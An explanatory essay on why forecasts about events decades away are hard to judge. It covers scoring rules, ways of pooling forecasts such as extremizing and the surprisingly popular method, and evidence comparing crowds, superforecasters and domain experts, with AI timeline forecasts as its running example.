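# Crowd aggregates and individual experts on questions that resolve in decades

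## Why forecasts about distant events are hard to judge

Long-range forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on events that lie years or decades ahead. People ordinarily judge a forecast by comparing it with the outcome once the question resolves, which happens when its answer becomes known under rules fixed in advance. For a question about 2045 or 2060, that comparison comes too late for those who have to act on the forecast. They must decide beforehand whether to believe a figure pooled from many people or the forecasts of individual experts.

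Forecasts about artificial intelligence can differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a median year of 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes regular AI forecasts, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

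The two forecasts use slightly different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires more ability than the panel's definition but sets no limit on cost. The forecasts were also made at different times, and Lifland and colleagues changed theirs mainly because of a report on AI-driven acceleration that came out after the panel had answered. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a gap of two decades. The two forecasts support nearly opposite choices for a ministry deciding this year whether to pay for a fifteen-year overhaul of how it trains accountants and translators, and the ministry can't wait until one proves right.

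### Crowds, experts and superforecasters

A crowd aggregate is one forecast computed from many people's forecasts, such as their median. The panel's forecast of 2050 is one. A domain expert is someone whose training and work are in the subject of the question. For AI, these experts have quite different backgrounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the same panel, lists highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts from non-governmental organisations. Forecasting when all office work will be automated requires knowledge from both economists and engineers, since each knows relevant things the other doesn't.

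A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. The panel's organisers apply the label to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They also accept top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The superforecasters came out of the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reported that the team's forecasts were more accurate than the simple average of the crowd.

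These groups overlap a good deal. Eli Lifland, lead author of the November forecast, works on AI full time and is also a superforecaster, ranked first in the research institute RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Ezra Karger, an economist and the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, talks about his own time as a superforecaster in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The panel's date of 2050 also combines the forecasts of many experts. Comparing crowds with experts therefore mixes up two questions: whether many people forecast better than one, and whether generalists with tested forecasting skill do better than specialists. Evidence on the first may be of little help in answering the second.

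### Scoring a single forecast

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that an event will happen by 2045, and another gives 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second scores 0.36. If it does, they score 0.64 and 0.16.

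The squaring matters because it makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, a score under which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting the probability they believe. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest, at zero, when the report equals the belief. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the expected penalty would be *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), and anyone who believed the probability was 20% would do best to report zero.

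Properness carries a condition. As Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out, it guarantees honesty only from forecasters who are neutral about risk and care about nothing except the expected reward. The choice among proper rules also makes a difference when probabilities are tiny. If one forecaster says 1% and another 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, which is hardly a distinction. The logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, comes to −4.6 and −6.9, with values nearer zero being better. Anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets minus infinity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule for rare catastrophes on that account. (They also write the Brier score in a doubled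 version that runs from 0 to 2, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 on their scale and 0.25 on the one used here.)

### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and 20% is the right probability. If they are scored on this event alone, the second forecaster will get the better score when the event happens, which it will 20% of the time, even though the two forecasts are 40 percentage points apart.

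Scoring forecasters on more questions makes it easier to tell which one is better, but how much easier depends on how far apart their forecasts are. Suppose the correct probability is 20% on each of ten independent questions. A forecaster who always says 60% will outscore one who always says 20% about 3% of the time and tie about 9% of the time. A forecaster who always says 30% will outscore the correct one about a third of the time over ten questions, and still about 9% of the time over a hundred. Good forecasters tend to differ by closer to ten points than forty. Questions about the same subject are also not independent. A single misjudgment about the pace of research could make a hundred forecasts about what AI will do by 2045 all wrong, and they would then provide only as much information as a few independent forecasts.

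The same arithmetic applies to the forecast from November 2026, although it resolves soon. Lifland and colleagues gave a probability between 35% and 65% that AI would not have automated white-collar work by January 2028. If it has not, the ministry would learn something about the next year's risk but little about whose judgment to trust for the 2040s.

With enough resolved forecasts, an analyst can measure calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should occur. Discrimination is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. If thirty of a hundred questions resolve yes, someone who answers 30% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and averages a Brier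 score of 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% on forty of those questions, of which twenty-four resolve yes, and 10% on the other sixty, of which six do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but averages a better score, 0.15, entirely because they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Planners need forecasters with both skills, but they cannot measure either skill from a single forecast.

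Even a long list of scores doesn't show a forecaster's skill without a comparison, because easy questions produce good scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so the practical approach is to compare forecasters on the same questions. That requires many forecasters and known answers, and questions about distant events don't have known answers yet.

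### What a delay of decades takes away

When questions in a forecasting tournament resolve, organisers can reward effort and honesty, identify skilled forecasters, and correct pooled forecasts. Waiting twenty or thirty years for resolution makes each of these harder, in somewhat different ways.

The first problem with rewarding accuracy on distant questions is that the delay shrinks the reward. Suppose a sponsor promises each forecaster $100 minus $100 times their Brier score. A forecaster whose first guess is 30%, and who could get to the correct 20% with a week of reading, would improve their expected score by 0.01 and their expected payment by one dollar. If that dollar arrives in twenty-five years, then at 5% interest it is worth about thirty cents today. Lehmann makes the general point with a simple model in which finding things out has a cost. Without any reward for accuracy, a forecaster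 who cares only about pay will not bear even a small cost to learn more.

A long wait for scoring weakens the incentive for effort more than the incentive for honesty. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by a constant, so reporting one's true belief remains the best strategy even if the chance of eventual scoring is small. But a forecaster may weigh a reward of thirty cents against other things they want, such as attention, funding, or a policy they favour. Lifland and colleagues argue in the same post for pausing or slowing frontier AI development. That isn't evidence that they shaded their numbers, and people who sell AI have interests too, but a distant score does little to discourage anyone from shading. Karger and colleagues expect forecasters to feel less accountable when they must wait ten or twenty years for results, and they cite earlier work by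 Tetlock in which delayed feedback was associated with bolder, theory-driven forecasts. The model leaves out the many people who care about being right for its own sake.

Identifying skilled forecasters requires repeated rounds of questions. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, so organisers could pick out strong performers in one year and test them again the next. If questions take twenty-five years to resolve, a forecaster can complete one round in a working life and perhaps part of another. By the time the results are known, many of the best forecasters will have retired, and their methods may no longer suit current conditions.

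Studying old forecasts avoids the wait for results, but a researcher at Open Philanthropy who looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and being right half the time suggests overconfidence if they were 90% sure but good calibration if they were 50% sure. Usually there was no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, and often there was no plan to check them at all.

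Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026), but the forecast as reported carries no probability, so nobody will be able to give it a Brier score. Even when researchers publish careful numbers, they may be forecasting different milestones. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts named researchers' forecasts beside the crowd forecast from the website Metaculus under one definition, but describes that definition as "a bit of a stretch" for some of the researchers.

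Correcting a pooled forecast also requires a record of how past forecasts turned out. If events to which a crowd gave a 70% chance have happened 85% of the time, an organiser can use that record to decide how far to raise the crowd's next 70% forecast. No comparable record exists for the crowd's forecasts of events in 2050. Using the adjustment from six-month questions assumes that people err in the same direction on short-range and long-range forecasts. They might be underconfident about events six months away and overconfident about events decades away, in which case the adjustment would make the long-range forecast worse.

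Catastrophes raise a separate problem, even when the wait is short. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm fails, there is no payment, so the employee cares only about the score if it survives. In that case the outcome is 0, the Brier score is *p*², and the best report is zero, whatever the employee believes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which normally makes honest reports the best strategy, but here it rewards denying the risk. The same holds for a forecaster asked about a pandemic or a war that would leave nobody able or willing to pay.

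### Accuracy and careful reporting

The ministry faces two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whose forecast is likely to be closer to the truth. This depends on what people know and how well they reason, and the evidence is track records, mostly over shorter periods, and the mathematics of pooling forecasts. The second is how to get people to report carefully when no one can check their forecasts, which is a problem of incentives. Researchers have proposed paying forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say (reciprocal scoring), or scoring them on early indicators, which are questions that resolve soon and seem to bear on the distant one.

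Forecasters who work hard and report exactly what they believe can still share a mistake. Karger and colleagues concede that, under their own proposal, two teams may converge on a misconception. Forecasters with excellent records also sometimes give careless estimates for 2060 because nothing depends on their answers.

The group that forecasts more accurately may not be better at every part of the work. Karger and colleagues expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. They suspected that specialists would be better at choosing which early warning signs to watch, but that this advantage would be partly offset because specialists are slower to notice when events depart from their theories. They gave even odds that mixed teams would outperform both groups.

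## What pooling forecasts can and cannot correct

The simplest way to combine the forecasts of a mixed team of superforecasters and specialists into one number is to average them. Averaging cancels mistakes that forecasters make independently, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share, and it can give too little weight to something only a few of them know.

### What an average guarantees

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%, which average 20.3%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.087, while the averaged forecast scores 0.041. If the event does happen, the forecasters score 0.680 on average and the averaged forecast scores 0.635. Averaging improves the score by 0.045 in both cases.

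That is no coincidence. Write *xᵢ* for each forecast, *c* for their average and *θ* for the truth. Each forecaster's error, *xᵢ* − *θ*, is the sum of *xᵢ* − *c* and *c* − *θ*. When these sums are squared and averaged over the forecasters, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *θ*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *c*)².

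The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Since variance can't be negative, the crowd never scores worse than its members do on average. It can easily score worse than its best member, as it does here if the event doesn't happen and the first forecaster's squared error is 0.0001. The guarantee is therefore useful to a ministry that can't tell which forecaster is best, as is usually the case for questions about 2045.

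Recruiting people who disagree doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate, because wild guesses increase the members' average error as well as their spread, and the two increases can cancel out. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked people how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had. The crowd's estimate beat most individual estimates each time, yet they found no significant correlation between the diversity of the estimates and the crowd's error. They describe this as disagreeing with the theorem, but no data can contradict the theorem, because it is an identity that holds for any set of numbers. Their result instead suggests that diversity alone doesn't predict accuracy.

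### How shared errors limit a crowd

How much a larger crowd helps depends on how far its members' errors are related. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average contains *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, all divided by *n*²:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

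If the forecasters also share a bias, the expected squared error of their average forecast is its variance plus the square of that bias. Recruiting more people shrinks only the (1 − *r*)/*n* term in that variance.

With *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts has an error variance of 0.505, about the same as the 0.5 for two independent forecasts. Averaging a million would hardly reduce it further. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44, which is not extreme for people in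 one profession.

Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of pooling when the forecasts are dates. Suppose a typical forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of twelve years. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the average of a hundred forecasts would typically miss by a little over one year. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 and a shared bias of ten years too late, the average would typically miss by about 13 years, compared with 16 for one person. People who forecast AI read many of the same reports and try the same models, so their errors are probably correlated, and the number of people in a survey is a poor guide to how much independent evidence it contains.

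### Noise and differing information

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, divide forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information. Noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome. Averaging is sensible when two forecasters have the same evidence and disagree only because of noise, but if they disagree because each has seen something the other hasn't, the average leaves some of that evidence unused.

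Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two experts forecast whether tomorrow's flip will come up heads. Each has seen one earlier flip come up heads, which raises the probability from one half to two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is two thirds. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right pooled forecast is three quarters. Both experts report two thirds in either case, so someone who sees only their forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

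Sometimes no formula for pooling forecasts can recover what a group knows. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe two experts who each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and must forecast whether the bits differ. Each expert's best forecast is 50%, whichever bit they see. They could answer with certainty, but only by telling each other what they saw.

### The common pooling rules

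The forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50% give quite different results under different rules.

| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 20.3% |
| Median | 10% |
| Probit average | 11.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with an exponent of 1.5 | 3.2% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Here they are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 9.4%. The probit average is similar, but it converts each probability into a position on a bell curve, averages the positions and converts the result back.

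Taking the mean of probability forecasts reduces noise but tends to give a result too close to 50%. A forecaster who should say 98% can err much further down than up, so noise pulls the average towards the middle. Satopää and colleagues measured this using questions from the Good Judgment Project that were open for at most 180 days. For forecasters without training, the noise reduction from taking the mean improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07, but added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. The probit average avoided most of that loss.

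The median protects against careless or strategic answers. If the third forecaster says 99% instead of 50%, the median remains 10%. This is a drawback if the third forecaster has discovered something the others missed. The mean partly reflects a lone warning, since it can't fall below 16.7% when one of three forecasters says 50%. Someone worried about a catastrophe may prefer the mean for that reason, even if it is less accurate on ordinary questions.

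The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the mean to differences between small probabilities. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean falls only from 20.3% to 20.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 9.4% to 4.6%. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled forecast zero. Pooling this way makes sense when forecasters choose carefully between 1% and 0.1%, but it is risky when they type a small number to mean "unlikely".

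Every rule in the table except the last keeps the pooled forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* loosely defines means by this property. In the coin example, both experts say two thirds, so none of these rules can reach three quarters.

### Extremizing and its starting point

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability away from a starting point, usually 50%. The common method raises the odds to a power *a*, so a probability *p* becomes

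*pᵃ* / (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*).

In the coin example, the right exponent is 1.58 if the experts saw different flips and 1 if they saw the same one. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows more generally how the best amount of extremizing depends on how much forecasters' information overlaps. Superforecasters who work in teams share much of what they know, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that their average forecast often needs little or no extremizing.

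Suppose the three forecasters at 1%, 10% and 50% have all read the same report and differ only through noise, so that 9.4% is about right. Extremizing to 3.2% would then understate the risk by a factor of three. The expected Brier score would worsen by only about 0.004, which an organiser could easily miss, but someone deciding whether to insure against the event might choose differently at 3.2% than at 9.4%.

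The choice of exponent matters just as much. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) cites a study of more than 2,000 people forecasting international events, in which an exponent of about 2.5 worked best for crowds containing experts. A planner who took that exponent from questions about elections and applied it to a 9.4% forecast about 2050 would lower the forecast to 0.35%.

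The starting point can even change the direction of the adjustment. Extremizing away from 50% assumes that the forecasters would have said 50% before seeing their separate evidence. If they would have said 5% instead, their evidence has raised the probability to 9.4%, and extremizing should raise it further. With the same exponent of 1.5, the result is 12.7% instead of 3.2%.

Neyman and Roughgarden studied how much it helps to know the starting point when pooling forecasts. They measured a pooled forecast's improvement on the starting point as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' evidence, and looked for rules that do well in the worst case. They assumed that additional evidence has diminishing value, which rules out cases like the two random bits. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging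 and then extremizing away from a known starting point guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the guarantees fall to 14%, 25% and 31%. They also found that no rule can do much better than averaging if the starting point is unknown.

Their theory concerned estimates of quantities, but Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the idea on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Giving recent forecasts more weight, he got a Brier score of 0.122 for the mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing the geometric mean away from 50% improved its score to 0.111, whether he took the factor from the theory or fitted it to the questions. Extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved yes, improved it to 0.106. Sevilla notes that nobody could have known that exact rate beforehand, although it seems to have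 been fairly stable on Metaculus. For AI that automates all office work, it isn't clear which past events to use to estimate the rate.

### An aggregator that estimates the noise

Satopää also designed a regularized Bayesian aggregator, which uses the forecasts themselves and a shared starting probability to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. It assumes that each forecaster sees part of the relevant evidence and adds some noise. Differing evidence can explain only a limited amount of disagreement, so the aggregator attributes any excess to noise. It then considers the possible divisions between noise and information, weights each by how well it fits the forecasts, and computes a pooled probability. The aggregator usually extremizes a large crowd's forecast away from the starting probability, but it can move a small, noisy crowd's forecast back towards it.

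*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* tested the rule on a four-year forecasting tournament, where it improved on the Brier score of simple averaging by about 20%, almost entirely through better calibration. The rule needs no past scores, which makes it attractive for unusual questions. But Satopää and colleagues found no significant advantage over averaging when the forecasters were superforecasters. When most of a crowd had worked in one team, the rule did worse than the probit average because it treated some of the remaining noise as information.

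Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, did better than any of the formulas that don't use past scores. The comparison covered only one year of the tournament. The markets' main advantage was in drawing out information spread among traders. These contracts normally pay only once the outcome is known, so a market on 2050 would have to hold people's money for decades or settle in some other way.

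For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their probits. They reason that people are about equally ignorant of the distant future, so disagreement about it is mostly noise. This is plausible, but their longest forecast horizon was about 60 days. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared aggregation methods on forecasts made decades ago. Satopää's aggregator did better at five and ten years, and simple averaging did slightly better at twenty-five. People may not be equally ignorant about the future of AI, since staff at the leading companies can see models that outsiders can't.

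### Pooling dates

A full answer to an AI timeline question is a set of probabilities for different years, so the choice of what to average matters a great deal. Suppose one group spreads its probability evenly over 2027 to 2033, and an equally large group spreads it evenly over 2045 to 2075. Their medians are 2030 and 2060, which average to 2045. The first group thinks the event can't happen in that year, and the second gives it about a 3% chance.

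Averaging the probabilities year by year gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2033. The probability stays there until 2045 and reaches 75% in mid-2060. For the ministry considering a fifteen-year overhaul of training, a date of 2045 suggests that the plan will run its course, but the year-by-year average gives a 50% chance that AI will overtake it within seven years. Averaging every percentile of the two distributions, instead of just the medians, doesn't help, because the result runs from 2036 to 2054 and assigns no probability to the years in which the first group is certain the event will happen.

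Averaging the dates would be reasonable if both groups used the same model of progress and had made independent errors in measuring its inputs. The truth would then plausibly lie between them. If they hold rival theories, one of which is roughly right, the middle is the least likely place to find the answer, and the year-by-year average describes the situation better. Disagreements about AI timelines look more like the second case, because people disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development and how long businesses will take to adopt it. (Equal weights are a further assumption, and a planner with reason to trust one theory more can change them.)

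A median of many people's dates can shift sharply when opinion is divided. If 51 of 100 panelists say 2060 and 49 say 2030, the median is 2060, but it moves to 2030 if two people change their minds. A single date can also hide the chance that the event never happens. The panel's date of 2050 comes with only an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century, so it implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 rather than 50%.

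Extremizing can also apply to dates. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that weighted averages of numerical forecasts are under-confident when forecasters use very different information, and corrects them by moving them away from the value expected before anyone sees evidence. For AI, people would first have to agree on that value. A pooled date of 2045 should become earlier if the value is 2060, but later if it is 2035.

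### How much weight an expert deserves beside a crowd

The ministry might have one expert it trusts and a crowd aggregate, and want to combine them. Let the expert's error variance be *Ve*, the crowd's *Vc*, and the covariance of their errors *C*. If neither is biased and the expert gets weight *w*, the combined forecast has an error variance of

*w*²*Ve* + (1 − *w*)²*Vc* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the least error:

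*w* = (*Vc* − *C*) / (*Ve* + *Vc* − 2*C*).

The crowd of a hundred from earlier has a variance of 0.505. An expert with a variance of 0.6 is much better than an ordinary member of the crowd, whose variance is 1, but not as good as the whole crowd. If the covariance between the expert's errors and the crowd's is 0.4, the expert should get about 34% of the weight, and the combination has a variance of 0.469, lower than either achieves alone. The expert improves the forecast because their errors are partly different from the crowd's. If the covariance rose to 0.505, the crowd's own variance, the expert's weight would fall to zero.

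The expert's weight therefore depends heavily on the covariance, which is difficult to estimate. If the covariance is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the weight drops from 34% to about 5%. If it is 0.52, the weight is negative, so the best combination would move the crowd's forecast away from the expert's. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), which develops a way to pool whole distributions when errors are related, also finds the pooled distribution quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

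An analyst would ordinarily estimate all three numbers from the expert's and the crowd's past errors on the same questions. Hardly anyone has such a record for forecasts twenty-five years ahead, and the two sets of errors may be smaller and less closely related on six-month questions than on questions about 2050. Weights could also come from scores on test questions with known answers, if skill on those questions carries over to long-range forecasts.

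Equal weights don't have to be estimated, and they are often nearly as accurate as the ideal weights. In the example, weighting the expert and the crowd equally gives an error variance of 0.476, compared with 0.469 for the ideal weights and 0.505 for the crowd alone. Equal weighting therefore achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement over the crowd without any data. In the tournament data, Satopää and colleagues found that simply averaging superforecasters' forecasts did as well as methods that used past performance, except shortly before questions resolved. Equal weights are a poorer choice when one source is clearly much worse, or when the expert's forecast is mostly based on the crowd's.

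### Finding informed minorities

Meta-predictions, which are forecasts of what other people will forecast or say, can identify knowledgeable people without waiting for outcomes. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) starts with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others will get it wrong. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the "surprisingly popular" method chooses it for that reason.

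To see why this might work more generally, suppose people know that 60% would say yes if the right answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. The majority says yes either way, so a majority vote can't show which answer is right. But people who aren't sure of the answer will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said yes than predicted, so the right answer is no. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always identify the right answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and the same confidence.

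The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each of them leaned towards a low price. Majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter, which made the panel lean further towards low prices. An average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

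Those questions already had answers. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on future events and found smaller gains. For 216 American football games, it picked 51.4% of winners when applied to all participants, worse than the majority's 53.9%. Among those who had done best on a football quiz, it picked 60.2%, against the majority's 59.0%. For 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, it picked 82.7% among the best-informed participants, against the majority's 79.6%. For 465 basketball games predicted by knowledgeable fans, it picked 67.3%, against the majority's 65.9%. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight did better in all three studies.

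The method requires people who are actually knowledgeable. In the election study, it got only 71.8% right among participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, while a simple majority vote of the same people got 77.3%. This is a problem for long-range forecasting, because organisers can test what people know about a subject but can't yet test whether that knowledge helps them predict it.

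The original surprisingly popular method also gives only a yes-or-no answer or a category, while planners usually want a probability. Martinie and colleagues weight each person's probability by how far it differs from the average answer that person expects from others, assuming that people with unusual evidence know it is unusual. Across 500 true-or-false science statements from school material, their method, with extremizing, improved the Brier score by about 0.066 over a simple average. In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) developed a version of the surprisingly popular method that accounts for confidence, and it beat the original on a set of 500 problems.

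A related method called pivoting is meant to correct a problem described in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*: a simple average gives too much weight to information everyone shares and too little to what people know privately. In its simplest form, pivoting moves the average forecast away from the average meta-prediction by the gap between them. If people give an event 30% on average but expect others to say 20%, the pooled forecast becomes 40%. In tests Lehmann reviews, pivoting helped less as the tasks became more realistic. It clearly improved on the simple average for artificial coin problems, improved on it less for grocery prices, and reduced error by only about 1% for college basketball. Lehmann also points out that Prelec and colleagues compared their method with majority voting, which forecasters don't usually consider a serious way to combine forecasts.

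Even when it works perfectly, the surprisingly popular method finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have now. For a question about whether global temperature will rise by a given amount, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". They also warn that people can manipulate the result by predicting too few votes for the answer they favour, and propose a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this. The method is also harder to apply to AI timelines, because people know from regular surveys roughly what everyone else thinks. An engineer who expects automation by 2030 and a crank both know that the panel's median is 2050. If everyone can predict the survey's results, no answer will be surprisingly popular, even if the engineer is right.

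## Crowds and experts compared on questions that resolved within a few years

When questions resolve within a few years, researchers can check whether an engineer like that one knows better than the panel. The studies that have done this make three different comparisons, though people often cite them all as comparisons of crowds with experts. Some compare a pooled forecast with the individual forecasts that went into it, some compare specialists with people from outside the subject, and some compare people chosen for past accuracy with people nobody has tested. A team of superforecasters that beats a lone professor differs from the professor in all three ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

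### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts and published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Most looked between one and five years ahead. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a question usually offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

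Tetlock compared the experts with a baseline that gave each outcome a probability of one third. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than this baseline and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of these.

Popular accounts exaggerated how poorly the experts did. A 2006 article in the Journal of Accountancy claimed that they were no more accurate than dart-throwing monkeys. Tetlock and colleagues reject that claim, although they agree that the experts struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Tschoegl and Armstrong are harsher, stressing that forecasters often did worse than if they had assigned equal probabilities to every outcome. Both descriptions can be right because the average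 combines groups with different results. Gardner and Tetlock report that one group of experts did much worse than random guessing and another did better.

An expert who scores close to the chimpanzee can still know something about the subject. Suppose an expert always gives 60% to one outcome and 20% to each of the other two. Someone guessing at random would pick the right favourite a third of the time, but if the Brier score is averaged over the three outcomes, this expert must pick it about 47% of the time to match the chimpanzee. An expert who picks it 45% of the time clearly knows something but still scores worse than the chimpanzee, because 60% was too confident.

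In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, published in Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for the chimpanzee, which stands for random guessing. Tetlock left out the "dumb questions" that any expert would get right, and his ready-made categories kept the chimpanzee from giving absurd answers. Caplan also notes that the only laypeople in the book, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimpanzee. This is a fair defence of experts against the public, but not against the rule that predicted more of the same, which was tested on the same questions and categories.

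The book is also weaker evidence for generalists than many people remember. Tetlock found little difference between specialists and "dilettantes", but the dilettantes were also experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own areas. Gavin Leech points this out in the discussion below Leech and Yagudin (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by two researchers at the consultancy Arb. Tetlock's result therefore suggests that a scholar of Poland can forecast Brazilian politics about as well as a scholar of Brazil. It doesn't show how either would compare with a skilled amateur.

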